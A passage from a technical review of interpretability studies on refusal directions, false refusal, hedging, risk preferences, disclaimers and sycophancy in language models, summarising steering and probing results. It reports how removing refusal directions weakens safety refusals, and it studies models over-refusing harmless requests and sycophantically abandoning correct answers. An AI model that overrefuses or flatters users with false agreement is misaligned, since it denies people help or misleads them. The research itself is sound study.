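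They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, *representational independence*. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one doesn't change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other at any layer. Several refusal directions came close to meeting this criterion, including some that were independent of the original difference in means. Each new direction tended to have a weaker effect than the last, but removing several together had a larger effect than removing one, which suggests that they contribute partly separately to refusal.

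A search of this kind might find directions that the model never uses on real text. To check, the researchers changed the wording of prompts and found that they could greatly reduce the activations' component along one of the independent directions, so at least that direction responds to text. However, the search fitted all the vectors to the same target replies, which the researchers had generated using the original refusal direction. It was therefore likely to find different ways of producing the same kind of refusal, and could have missed mechanisms that produce other kinds.

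### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues varied the reason for declining, computing a separate direction for each of eleven categories of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B-Chat. Six categories concerned safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two concerned the model's limits, including requests that treat it as human, and two concerned incomplete or indeterminate requests. The last was false refusal of harmless prompts.

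In Gemma, the refusal directions for different categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. The similarity was 0.92 between hate speech and crime, and 0.13 between general safety and incomplete requests. The directions formed two groups, one for safety and content policy and the other for capability limits and unclear requests. Directions computed from different prompts in the same category had average similarities of at least 0.95, so sampling error doesn't explain the differences between categories.

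The differences could still have come from the prompts' subject matter. Joad and colleagues sorted the prompts into 18 subjects and found that each refusal category covered many of them. They also rewrote prompts to invite another kind of refusal while keeping the subject the same, then recomputed the directions and steered Gemma with them. When they turned safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities, the number of replies that cited its limits rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites had smaller effects on the reasons given, and two had no clear effect. These results suggest that the directions reflect the reason for refusing, at least in part.

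Despite these differences, adding the directions had similar effects on refusal rates. The test set had 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and each model refused half of each group without steering. At a steering strength of 100, each of the eleven directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones.

Agreement at that strength is weak evidence, because any strong enough push towards refusal makes the model refuse everything. The directions were easier to tell apart at a strength of 30, where Gemma refused 91% to 99% of harmful prompts and 38% to 82% of harmless ones, depending on the direction. Safety directions generally took effect at lower strengths than the others. Joad and colleagues emphasise that the curves nevertheless have a common shape, with refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rising together. The direction for incomplete requests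 is a clear exception, as it had almost no effect on refusal rates in Qwen.

The directions differed more in the reasons the model gave for refusing. Steering Gemma with the direction for requests that treat it as human made it cite its own limits in all 25 test replies, even though the prompts were harmful. With the general safety direction, it cited safety or ethics in all 25. The contrast was weaker in the other models, where the first direction also most often produced safety refusals.

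The effect of removing a refusal direction also depends on the reason for refusing. After Joad and colleagues removed a direction derived from safety refusals, Gemma no longer refused any of the test prompts about hate speech, crime or inappropriate topics. But it still refused 34% to 45% of requests that were unclear, beyond its abilities or addressed to it as if it were human, down from 100% before the removal.

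The researchers put the remaining refusal rate in these categories at roughly 0.3 to 0.5 across the three models, but the individual figures for Llama and Qwen range from 0.11 to 0.49. The Llama and Qwen figures are also harder to interpret because the researchers chose the test prompts based on what Gemma refused, so there is no starting refusal rate for the other two models. Llama still refused 43% of one set of safety prompts, so safety refusals are not cleanly separated from other refusals.

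Adding any of the eleven directions strongly could make Gemma refuse almost everything, but removing any one of them reversed at most 14.1% of refusals on a mixed set of prompts that Gemma normally refused. The directions were therefore sufficient for refusal but mostly not necessary. One of them was a general safety direction, so the stronger removal result above depended on which safety prompts the researchers used. A direction computed from a mixture of all the categories had a much broader effect, which suggests a common component that most of the single-category averages captured poorly.

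### A shared core of features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for the common component. For each category, they ranked Gemma's 16,384 SAE features at a given layer by how much more often each feature was active on refused prompts than on answered harmless ones. Between 878 and 893 of the top 1,000 features were the same in all eleven categories, depending on the layer. Other features, such as those for requests to transcribe audio or predict exact future events, were in the top 1,000 for only one or a few categories.

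The researchers conclude that refusal has a reusable core of features and others specific to particular subjects and styles. The size of the core is uncertain. An SAE activates only a few features at a time, and the researchers examined a single token position, so fewer than 1,000 features may have distinguished refused from answered prompts. If so, features that did not differ between the two groups would have filled the rest of each 1,000-feature list and inflated the overlap.

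A causal test supports the general idea better. For each category, Joad and colleagues averaged the directions of only ten top-ranked features and added the result to the activations. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts again rose together, and randomly chosen features had much weaker effects.

The meaning of the shared features is less clear, because their automatically generated labels varied between categories. One feature was labelled "Commissioned public-harm communications" on the combined data and "Unsupported modality request" on requests that the model couldn't fulfil. The feature might represent something common to both, such as a request that the model shouldn't carry out, or it might be active in unrelated situations.

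### One control over many parts

"Refusal has one knob" means that changing the model's activations along one direction raises or lowers how often it refuses. "Refusal has one representation" means that the model uses the same direction whenever it refuses, whatever the reason. The second claim is much stronger, and the first can be true without it.

Suppose activations have three entries that measure, in order, the push towards refusal, safety concerns, and the model's inability to do the task. The model refuses whenever the first entry exceeds 0.5. Ordinary answers have the activation (0, 0, 0), safety refusals have (2, 2, 0), and capability refusals have (2, 0, 2).

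The difference in means is then s = (2, 2, 0) for safety refusals and c = (2, 0, 2) for capability refusals. Their cosine similarity is 4/8 = 0.5, in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues found typical. Adding half of s to an ordinary answer gives (1, 1, 0), and adding half of c gives (1, 0, 1). Both activations exceed the threshold by the same amount, so the model refuses both times, but for different reasons.

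Removal gives a different result. Taking the component along s out of a safety refusal leaves (0, 0, 0), and the model answers. Taking it out of a capability refusal leaves

(2, 0, 2) − (4/8)(2, 2, 0) = (1, −1, 2)

The first entry has fallen from 2 to 1, which is still enough for refusal. If the threshold were closer to 1 and activations varied from prompt to prompt, only some capability refusals would survive, as happened in Gemma.

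Venkatesh and Kurapath make a similar argument that different vectors can steer a model in the same way. But the two vectors in this example match only in whether they make the model refuse, and they may still affect its wording or stated reasons differently.

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of structure in real models. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, one request was beyond the model's knowledge, often because it concerned something fictional, and another was unsafe or invaded someone's privacy. The other two were answerable versions of these. For example, a question about finding a phone number might concern an invented organisation, a private individual or a public office. The researchers tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, along with versions they had trained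 on both kinds of refusal.

The knowledge and safety directions had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most, much higher than most of the similarities between safety and non-safety categories in Joad and colleagues' study. More closely matched prompts may explain part of the gap, since Joad and colleagues compared most categories with the same general pool of harmless prompts. The studies also used different kinds of non-safety refusal, and choosing the layer with the highest agreement biases the similarities upward.

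Son and colleagues also split each direction into a shared part, along the line midway between the two, and a specific part perpendicular to it. The shared part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95, out of a total of 1. This sounds like strong additional evidence, but it follows from the cosine similarity c, because the length of the shared part is always

√((1 + c)/2)

With c = 0.70, this gives 0.92. Even perpendicular directions would have a shared part of 0.71.

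Their probes provide separate evidence. Probes trained to distinguish safety refusals from answerable requests were 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals. Probes trained on knowledge refusals were only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. The two kinds of refusal therefore have something in common, but the boundaries learned from them are not interchangeable.

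Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason in its last layers. The shared final-layer direction made tokens such as "sorry" and "regret" more likely. The difference between the two directions separated words such as "presently", on the knowledge side, from "illegal" and "privacy", on the safety side. In example replies, steering with the specific parts also shifted the stated reason.

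The order of the two steps is less certain than their existence. The knowledge and safety activations diverged sharply along the specific direction only in the last layers, but the researchers did not adjust these projections for the size of the activations, which tends to grow from layer to layer. Probe accuracy already differed in early layers, so some information about the reason for refusing may be present well before the final wording is determined.

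## Caution short of refusal

Caution includes disclaimers, hedged wording and advice to see a professional, as well as a preference for low-risk options. It is easily confused with refusal, recognition of harm and real uncertainty. Four possible replies to the question "Can I descale my kettle with vinegar?" show the differences:

| What the reply shows | Reply |
|---|---|
| Refusal | I can't advise on household chemicals. |
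| Recognition of harm | Yes, boil equal parts vinegar and water, then rinse. Don't add bleach, because the mixture gives off chlorine gas. |
| Uncertainty | I think so, but I don't know whether vinegar damages the coating in your model. |
| Caution | Yes, vinegar generally works. I'm only an AI, though, so you may wish to consult an appliance specialist. |

The warning about bleach names a specific danger, while the cautious reply adds qualifications unrelated to kettles. A model can also represent a request as harmful and answer it without mentioning the harm, as the models Zhao and colleagues studied did. Uncertainty is harder to tell from caution, because "I'm not sure" can express either. One test is to ask the same question many times. If the model gives the same correct answer every time, its hedge probably doesn't reflect uncertainty.

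Disclaimers and recommendations to see a professional don't always occur together. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) counts "I am not qualified to give medical advice" as a disclaimer, but not a suggestion to consult a doctor. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) recorded both in 41 models' replies to mental-health questions. According to a judge model, 85% of the 35,055 replies recommended a professional, but only 11% included a disclaimer. Qwen 3.5 Plus gave patients a disclaimer in 91% of its replies, while GPT-5.6 Sol almost never gave one, though both nearly always recommended a professional. The judge may have overcounted these recommendations, since it found them in 85% of replies in a validation sample, while human coders found them in 74%. Even so, a direction that controls one of these habits may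 not control the other.

### False refusal

Researchers have tried to stop models from refusing harmless requests without weakening their refusals of harmful ones. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) used requests that only sound harmful, such as "how do I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a program. They took the difference in mean activations between these pseudo-harmful requests and ordinary harmless ones as a false-refusal vector, w. With w removed, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered all the pseudo-harmful test requests, but it also answered 46.1% of harmful ones, up from 2.3%.

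The false-refusal vector therefore overlapped with the direction for proper refusal, v. Wang, Hu and colleagues subtracted the overlap:

w′ = w − λ(w · v)v

Here v has length 1. With λ = 1, w′ is perpendicular to v, so removing w′ from an activation doesn't change its projection onto v. For example, if v = (1, 0) and w = (2, 1), then w′ = (0, 1). Removing w′ turns the activation (3, 4) into (3, 0), whose projection onto v is still 3.

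After this correction, Llama answered 65.6% of the pseudo-harmful requests, up from 14.8%, and it answered only 3.1% of the harmful ones. Across five models, compliance with pseudo-harmful requests rose by 13 to 51 percentage points, and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than one point.

Lowering λ leaves some of the overlap in w′, so removing w′ also affects borderline requests. In the researchers' example, a user asks about cutting off a fish's head, and an overcautious model warns that this could harm the fish's health. But they identified refusals mainly by openings such as "I'm sorry", so an answer full of needless warnings could count as a success. Removing their vector reduces false refusal but may not reduce caution within answers.

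False refusal may not have a single direction either. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B harmless tasks involving alarming text, such as classifying the sentiment of a question about killing someone. The average false-refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the usual refusal direction. Removing the usual direction reduced false refusals from 55% to 25%, but proper refusals fell further, from 65% to 20%.

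Steering each task separately eliminated the false refusals, but proper refusals still fell from 65% to 30%. Maskey and colleagues conclude that the direction of false refusal depends on the task. Their main dataset contained only 48 false refusals, all in translation and sentiment analysis, though they report a similar pattern in a larger set of twelve tasks.

### From flat refusals to alternatives

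A model that should decline a request can still explain why and suggest something safe. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that encourages this. They told models to decline harmful requests either with a reason and a safe alternative or in one short sentence. They took the difference in means between the two sets of responses as an "alternative" direction, then subtracted its component along the refusal direction.

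Their method first checks whether the activations for a request point towards refusal, on average across all layers. If they do, it adds both directions, with strengths that change as the reply gets longer:

refusal strength = a(1 − √(i/T))

alternative strength = b(1 + √(i/T))

Here i is the position of the current token and T is the maximum length, 512 tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, a was 1.5 and b was 1. By token 128, the refusal strength had fallen to 0.75 and the alternative strength had risen to 1.5, so the reply began as a refusal and moved towards an alternative.

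Steering raised the share of Llama's replies that offered a safe alternative from 22.4% to 61.1% on four sets of harmful requests, while refusal rates changed by little more than one percentage point. But 18.0% of the alternatives were unsafe, compared with 8.6% before steering. Because there were also many more alternatives, unsafe ones rose from about 2% to 13% of all replies. Qwen2.5-7B already offered safe alternatives in 84.3% of its replies, and steering didn't increase that figure.

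Adding the alternative direction alone raised Llama's rate of safe alternatives to 50.0%, while adding the refusal direction alone barely changed it. The style of a refusal can therefore change separately from the decision to refuse. The two styles differed in length, however, so the alternative direction may partly represent longer replies. The experiment did not test whether this direction changes warnings in answers to ordinary requests.

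### Hedging and the model's own uncertainty

Hedged wording has a more direct test. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, define *verbal uncertainty* by how an answer sounds to a listener:

verbal uncertainty = 1 − P(claim is true | answer, question)

The probability is the one a listener would assign, so "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" has a higher verbal uncertainty than "Bournemouth". A judge model scored answers to general-knowledge questions on this scale. The researchers then compared activations at the end of questions that drew very uncertain answers with those at the end of questions that drew very certain ones.

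Adding the resulting direction made Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B sound less certain, and subtracting it made them sound more certain, though the effect was weaker in Qwen. A direction computed from one set of questions also worked on two others. However, the contrast was between different questions, so the direction may partly reflect their difficulty or subject. The contrast also treated "I don't know" as an extreme form of hedging. Son and colleagues found that such replies have much in common with safety refusals, so the direction may also partly represent refusal.

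To measure the model's own uncertainty, Ji and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. They then calculated the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If ten answers agree, H is 0. If five name one city and five name another, H is log 2, or about 0.69. In Llama, verbal uncertainty had a correlation of 0.59 with entropy on one set of questions, 0.38 on another and only 0.05 on the third. The lowest figure may partly reflect a flaw in the measure, because a model that always replies "I don't know" sounds very uncertain but has an entropy near zero.

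A weak correlation doesn't show whether the two kinds of uncertainty share a direction. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) compared the directions, using confidence that models stated numerically. They trained one probe to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly and another to predict its stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, both probes worked on unseen questions, but the cosine similarity between their weights was below 0.04 at every layer.

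Computing the directions for confidence and accuracy as differences in means gave a different result. Their cosine similarity was up to 0.26 when the model rated its confidence without solving the problem, and fell as low as −0.63 when the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply. The two signals are therefore distinct, but the relation between them depends on the prompt and on how researchers compute the directions.

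On mathematics problems, steering changed Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence from 45.3% to 18.2% at the strongest negative setting and to 85.8% at the strongest positive one. But when the model also had to solve the problems, changing its stated confidence reduced its accuracy.

Suppressing hedges by the same amount in every answer can correct underconfidence in some answers while worsening overconfidence in others. Suppose a model states 60% confidence on two questions, but would be right 90% of the time on one and 30% on the other. Raising its confidence by 30 points corrects the first estimate and makes the second much worse.

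The strength of steering therefore needs to depend on how likely the model is to be right. Miao and Ungar estimated this likelihood from the activations, then steered the stated confidence to match, which made it four to seven times better calibrated. Ji and colleagues adjusted verbal uncertainty in a similar way. In Llama, confident false answers fell from 32.4% to 22.3% on average, but failures to answer rose from 19.1% to 27.9%. The adjustment did not remove needless hedges from correct answers, whose verbal uncertainty rose slightly, from 0.17 to 0.20.

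Doubt can also be useful while a model works towards an answer. *VERS* (2026) steered a reasoning model away from writing paragraphs of doubt, which cut its token use by 29.5% but lowered its accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. A steering direction built only from redundant doubt still lowered accuracy, by 3.7 points. Reversing the original direction added doubt, but a separate direction meant to increase doubt only made the output longer.

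### Avoiding risky options

Researchers can measure caution in a model's choices by offering it a gamble and reading the probability it gives each option. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) gave Gemma-2-9B pairs of gambles with prizes of $0, $50 and $100. After each choice, they paired the chosen gamble with a new random one. Over 3,000 choices, they inferred the model's preferences from the gambles it chose most often. They then fitted a vector that predicted these preferences from the model's activations.

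Adding the vector made the model more willing to take risks, such as choosing an 80% chance of $4,000 over a certain $3,000, and subtracting it made the model less willing. A vector computed from the difference between words such as "danger" and "safety" barely changed the model's choices. A direction that represents the topic of risk therefore may not affect whether the model avoids risk.

Subtracting the fitted vector also tended to make the model's comments on risky activities more disapproving, but the examples are inconsistent. Zhu and colleagues also tested a related vector, fitted to the amounts the model would pay for each gamble. Subtracting it should have made the model more cautious about motorcycling, but the model called riding "absolutely amazing" and mentioned the dangers only when they added the vector.

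Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested the link between words and choices in four models. They used two games, in which a player turns over cards or inflates a balloon for a growing reward and risks losing it, and two personality questionnaires. They compared each direction with random vectors:

| Source of the direction | Games: tests that beat random vectors | Questionnaires: median effect |
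|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taker or a personality | 0 of 40 | 6.6 to 8.9 |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 | 1.8 |

The last column gives effects in standard deviations of the random vectors' effects, and the researchers required an effect of at least 3.5. Kocielnik and colleagues could usually make a model describe itself as more cautious while it took more risks, or the reverse, by combining the two types of direction with opposite signs.

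Even between the two games, a risk-avoidance direction computed from choices in one kept only 7% of its effect in the other. The study is therefore good evidence for directions that control particular risky choices, but not for a general caution direction.

Detecting a model's attitude to risk doesn't guarantee control over it. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) trained a probe that accounted for about 80% of the variation in how a model adjusted to risk. Steering along the corresponding vector only suppressed behaviour, whereas steering along a tool-use vector with a nearly identical probe score changed how the model acted.

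Where steering works, it may allow finer adjustments than instructions do. In a lottery experiment, *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) found that telling agents to be "barely risky" had no effect, while "slightly risky" made them gamble even for very small prizes. Changing the strength of SAE features shifted their choices more gradually. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) reports similarly gradual shifts in a model's choices between shares and government bonds.

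### Disclaimers and professional advice

No known study has tested a direction for medical or legal disclaimers, or for advice to see a professional. The nearest evidence concerns disclaimers about being an AI, such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered Qwen3-1.7B with an SAE feature that was active when the model wrote such statements. On questions such as "Are you sentient?", the share of replies with a disclaimer changed as follows:

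| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Adding the feature made disclaimers rarer, which suggests that it did not simply control them. At +500, the model often wrote about contemplation and introspection, and most of those replies became repetitive. In Gemma-2-2B, subtracting a similar feature reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%, and the model began to speak as "we" in text that stayed mostly coherent. The label "disclaimer" described when the features were active better than it described their effects.

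*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) suggests that several SAE features involved in refusal express caution or a need for approval. This interpretation is based on the text that activates the features, so it doesn't show that they cause caution in ordinary answers. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) shows how such an inference can fail. In one small model, the refusal direction included features for hedging, politeness and apology, but only the feature for a refusal's usual opening word accounted for its causal effect. The apology feature was active in 97% of refusals, yet adding it never made a reply open with "Sorry".

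Researchers have used steering to test directions for hedged wording, stated confidence and certain risky choices, but it is still an assumption that disclaimers and advice to consult a professional depend on the refusal direction. To test this, researchers could remove that direction and count how often each appears in answers to requests that the model did not refuse even before the removal.

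## Sycophancy: one label for several behaviours

The word "sycophancy" covers several behaviours, and one of them can look exactly like honest agreement. Suppose a user asks how many legs a spider has:

| Behaviour | What happens |
|---|---|
| Giving in to pushback | The assistant answers "eight", the user asks "Are you sure?", and the assistant changes its answer to six. |
| Agreeing with a stated opinion | The user mentions believing that the answer is six, and the assistant answers "six". |
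| Praising the user | The assistant calls it a brilliant question, then answers "eight". |
| Genuine agreement | The user mentions believing that the answer is eight, and the assistant answers "eight". |

According to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a popular definition of sycophancy is favoring responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. That definition leaves out praise, which can accompany a correct answer. Applying it also requires some evidence that the model could have answered correctly, since a model that agrees with a mistake may not be able to. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) therefore counts only cases where a model changes its original answer to match the user's.

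If all four behaviours shared one direction, subtracting it would reduce flattery and false agreement together, but the assistant would also stop agreeing with users who are right.

### Agreement and praise

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. They used arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple facts, and separately varied whether the user's claim was correct and whether the reply contained praise. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. For each behaviour, they computed a difference in means.

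In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. The praise direction's similarity to each of them stayed below 0.2 at every layer. Four other models showed a similar pattern.

The early layers seem to represent agreement whether or not the user is right. Suppose activations have two entries, one for agreement with the user and one for the truth of the user's claim. Sycophantic agreement then has the direction (1, −k) and genuine agreement (1, k), where k is the strength of the truth signal. Their cosine similarity is

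(1 − k²)/(1 + k²)

This is 0.99 when k = 0.07 and 0.07 when k = 0.93. As with refusal, almost perpendicular directions can still share a component, which here is agreement.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also steered three models along each direction. These are the average effects across layers, in percentage points:

| Model | Sycophantic agreement: intended effect | Largest side effect | Praise: intended effect | Largest side effect |
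|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 | 1.0 | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 | 0.6 | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The side effects are changes in the other two behaviours. They were small for praise, which fits its separate direction.

The evidence that sycophantic and genuine agreement can change independently is weaker. On these easy questions, the unsteered model agreed with almost every correct claim and almost no incorrect ones. The researchers steered sycophantic agreement upwards, but a vector that increased every kind of agreement would have produced a similar result, because genuine agreement was already near its maximum. They steered genuine agreement downwards, but sycophantic agreement was already near zero and had little room to fall.

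On a harder set of questions about common misconceptions, unsteered Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its replies, which left more room for change. Steering along the sycophantic direction changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as the other behaviours. The corresponding ratio for the genuine-agreement direction was 2.9.

In a third test, users argued for a false belief over several turns. The sycophantic vector made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine-agreement vector. But the two vectors had similar effects on how often the model reversed its position, adding 0.14 and 0.10 reversals per conversation. Neither changed how much praise the model gave.

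Earlier researchers steered "sycophancy" successfully without separating these behaviours. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a difference in means computed from mixed examples still overlaps with each behaviour's direction. For example, if agreement is (1, 0) and praise is (0, 1), a mixed vector (1, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both. Subtracting the mixed vector reduces both behaviours, even though their directions are orthogonal.

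### Suppressing agreement with true statements

A fairer test of suppression starts with a model that often shows both kinds of agreement, so that either can fall. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) told Llama-3-8B to act as a friend in casual conversation, stated an opinion and asked whether the model agreed. On each of 25 topics, the model received two opposing opinions in separate conversations, such as "cats are better than dogs" and "dogs are better than cats".

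Testing both a statement and its reverse helps to distinguish sycophancy from a stable preference. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films but usually disagreed with the reverse, which suggests a preference rather than sycophancy. On seven topics, it agreed with each side more than 60% of the time, which Buchan classified as sycophantic.

Buchan computed a steering vector by subtracting the average activation before agreement from the average before disagreement. At the highest strength that kept replies coherent, agreement on the sycophantic topics fell by 89%, from a starting rate of 93.2%. Agreement with correct statements of well-established fact fell by 14%, from 95.7%. For example, the model became less likely to affirm that the Earth is round.

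The activations for sycophantic and factual agreement lay in largely different subspaces, which overlapped about half as much as subspaces from random splits of the same data. But the steering vector lay about equally in both, with a ratio of 0.90 to 0.97. This makes sense for a vector that contrasts agreement with disagreement. In the two-entry example, that contrast gives (1, 0), which has the same cosine similarity to (1, −1) and (1, 1). Buchan describes the distinction as readable from the activations but not "writable" with this vector.

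Why sycophantic agreement fell so much further is less clear. Buchan rules out the starting rates, which were similar, and suggests that the difference develops as the model writes. But similar rates near 100% can hide large differences in confidence. Suppose the model agrees with one statement with probability 97% and another with probability 99.99%. Twenty trials would barely distinguish them, but their log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), are about 3.5 and 9.2. If steering subtracts 5 from both, the probabilities become 18% and 98.5%. The same steering could therefore eliminate most casual agreement while barely changing agreement that reflects a confident belief.

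Changing the prompt also nearly eliminated this form of sycophancy. Agreement on the seven topics fell from 93% to 5% when Buchan dropped the friendly framing, and asking for an expert's honest assessment lowered it to 2%. At half its earlier strength, the steering vector still reduced agreement with correct facts from 100% to 70% under the neutral prompt, although there was hardly any sycophancy left to suppress.

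These results come from one model. In Mistral-7B, the same method reduced sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, which was too small a drop to test the method's side effects.

### Facts, opinions and "Are you sure?"

An assistant can give in to pushback by abandoning a fact or by adopting an opinion. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares the two. In the factual conversations, the assistant corrected a false claim, the user objected, and the assistant either accepted the claim or kept to its correction. In the opinion conversations, the assistant started out neutral, the user objected, and the assistant either endorsed the user's view or stayed neutral.

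They trained a probe on each type and tested it on both, with these AUROC values:

| Training data | Test data | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual | Opinion | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion | Factual | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The probes transferred well in Gemma and poorly in Llama. The two models differed in the same way under steering. The factual and opinion vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. In Gemma, either vector could change either type of sycophancy by at least 63 percentage points. In Llama, the opinion vector changed opinion sycophancy by 59 points, but the factual vector changed it by only 19.

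Whether factual and opinion sycophancy share a direction therefore depends on the model. Some of the difference between models may come from the data, since each model wrote its own final replies and the probes used activations from the end of those replies. Baez and colleagues balanced conversation length and used the same set of objections, but they acknowledge that other differences probably remain.

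They also tried to suppress both types in Llama. With one combined vector, the lowest rates they reached without spoiling the replies were 11% for factual sycophancy and 14% for opinion sycophancy. With two separate vectors, the rates were 9% and 7%. Part of this improvement could come from a larger search, since they could adjust two strengths instead of one.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found another division, between users who name an answer and users who only express doubt. They studied individual attention heads, which move information between tokens. They asked Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice science questions with and without a statement such as "I believe the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They then copied the output of one head from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and measured how far this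 restored the correct answer:

restoration = (Δcopied − Δopinion)/(Δplain − Δopinion)

Here Δ is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the user's answer. If Δ is 4 without the opinion, −2 with it and 1 after the copying, the restoration is 3/6, or 0.5.

The user's opinion began to affect the final token's activations at around layer 12, but the model did not retrieve an answer until layer 17. A small group of heads in the earlier layers carried the opinion. Removing a few of these heads eliminated most of the sycophantic agreement and hardly changed accuracy on questions where the user gave no opinion. The opinion was spread over more heads in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

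Chen and colleagues next varied how the user expressed the opinion. Eight of the ten most influential early heads stayed the same when the questions had no answer options, when the user described the answer without using any of its words, and when the user rejected the model's answer and then proposed another. Only four of the ten stayed the same when the user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

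Four shared heads is still far more than the 0.2 expected by chance among the model's 544 early heads, so the two mechanisms overlap. But several of the heads specific to plain doubt strongly encoded the model's original, correct answer. Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress that answer, so another can replace it. Intervening on the heads that carry a stated opinion could therefore miss much of what happens after a user asks "Are you sure?". Aamir and Bin Adil also used that kind of objection in their failed search for a capitulation direction.

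### Where the signal sits

A probe may detect sycophancy in many parts of a model where steering has little effect. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions from TruthfulQA, then responded with "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They trained probes on the residual stream, the attention heads and the MLPs (blocks that process each token separately). In Gemma, the probes reached 99.6% accuracy in the residual stream and 97.3% in the MLPs. The contrasting training examples included the model's second reply, so these probes may partly have detected wording such as "My apologies".

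The researchers then used the probes' weights as steering directions. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that became incorrect after the objection:

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random directions, attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
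| Probe direction, MLP | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe directions, attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |

Steering worked best in a few attention heads in the middle layers. These heads attended mainly to the user's doubt and the apologetic start of the reply, so steering them may interrupt the route by which the objection affects the new answer. In Llama, steering along random directions also reduced the rate by 9 points, so about 18 points of the reduction can be attributed to the probe directions.

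Steering improved accuracy in different ways in the two models. Before steering, Gemma lost about 21 percentage points of accuracy by abandoning correct answers and gained about 11 by correcting wrong ones. After steering, it lost 19 and gained 18, so most of the improvement came from extra corrections. In Llama, the loss fell from 27 points to 13 and the gain hardly changed, as expected if steering reduced capitulation.

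The benefit was smaller on MMLU. Steering Llama's heads reduced the rate there from 63.9% to 58.8%, about the same as the instruction achieved.

In several examples, the steered model still opened with "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies" and then gave the correct answer. Steering could change the answer without changing the deferential tone, as one might expect if praise and agreement have separate directions.

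Another set of heads seems to carry information about whether the user is wrong. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) compared how strongly each head responded to false statements on their own and to false opinions from a user. Across twelve models, a median of 67% of the most responsive heads were the same in both cases. When Pandey silenced the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging statements went from 69% to 70%.

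Pandey's result and that of Chen and colleagues, who reduced sycophancy by removing heads, can both be right because the two studies may have targeted different kinds of heads. Chen and colleagues removed heads that carry the user's opinion, which should reduce false agreement. Pandey found heads by contrasting wrong opinions with correct ones, a method that Chen and colleagues argue picks out heads that track truth. If so, removing them should increase false agreement, because the model loses a signal that the user is mistaken.

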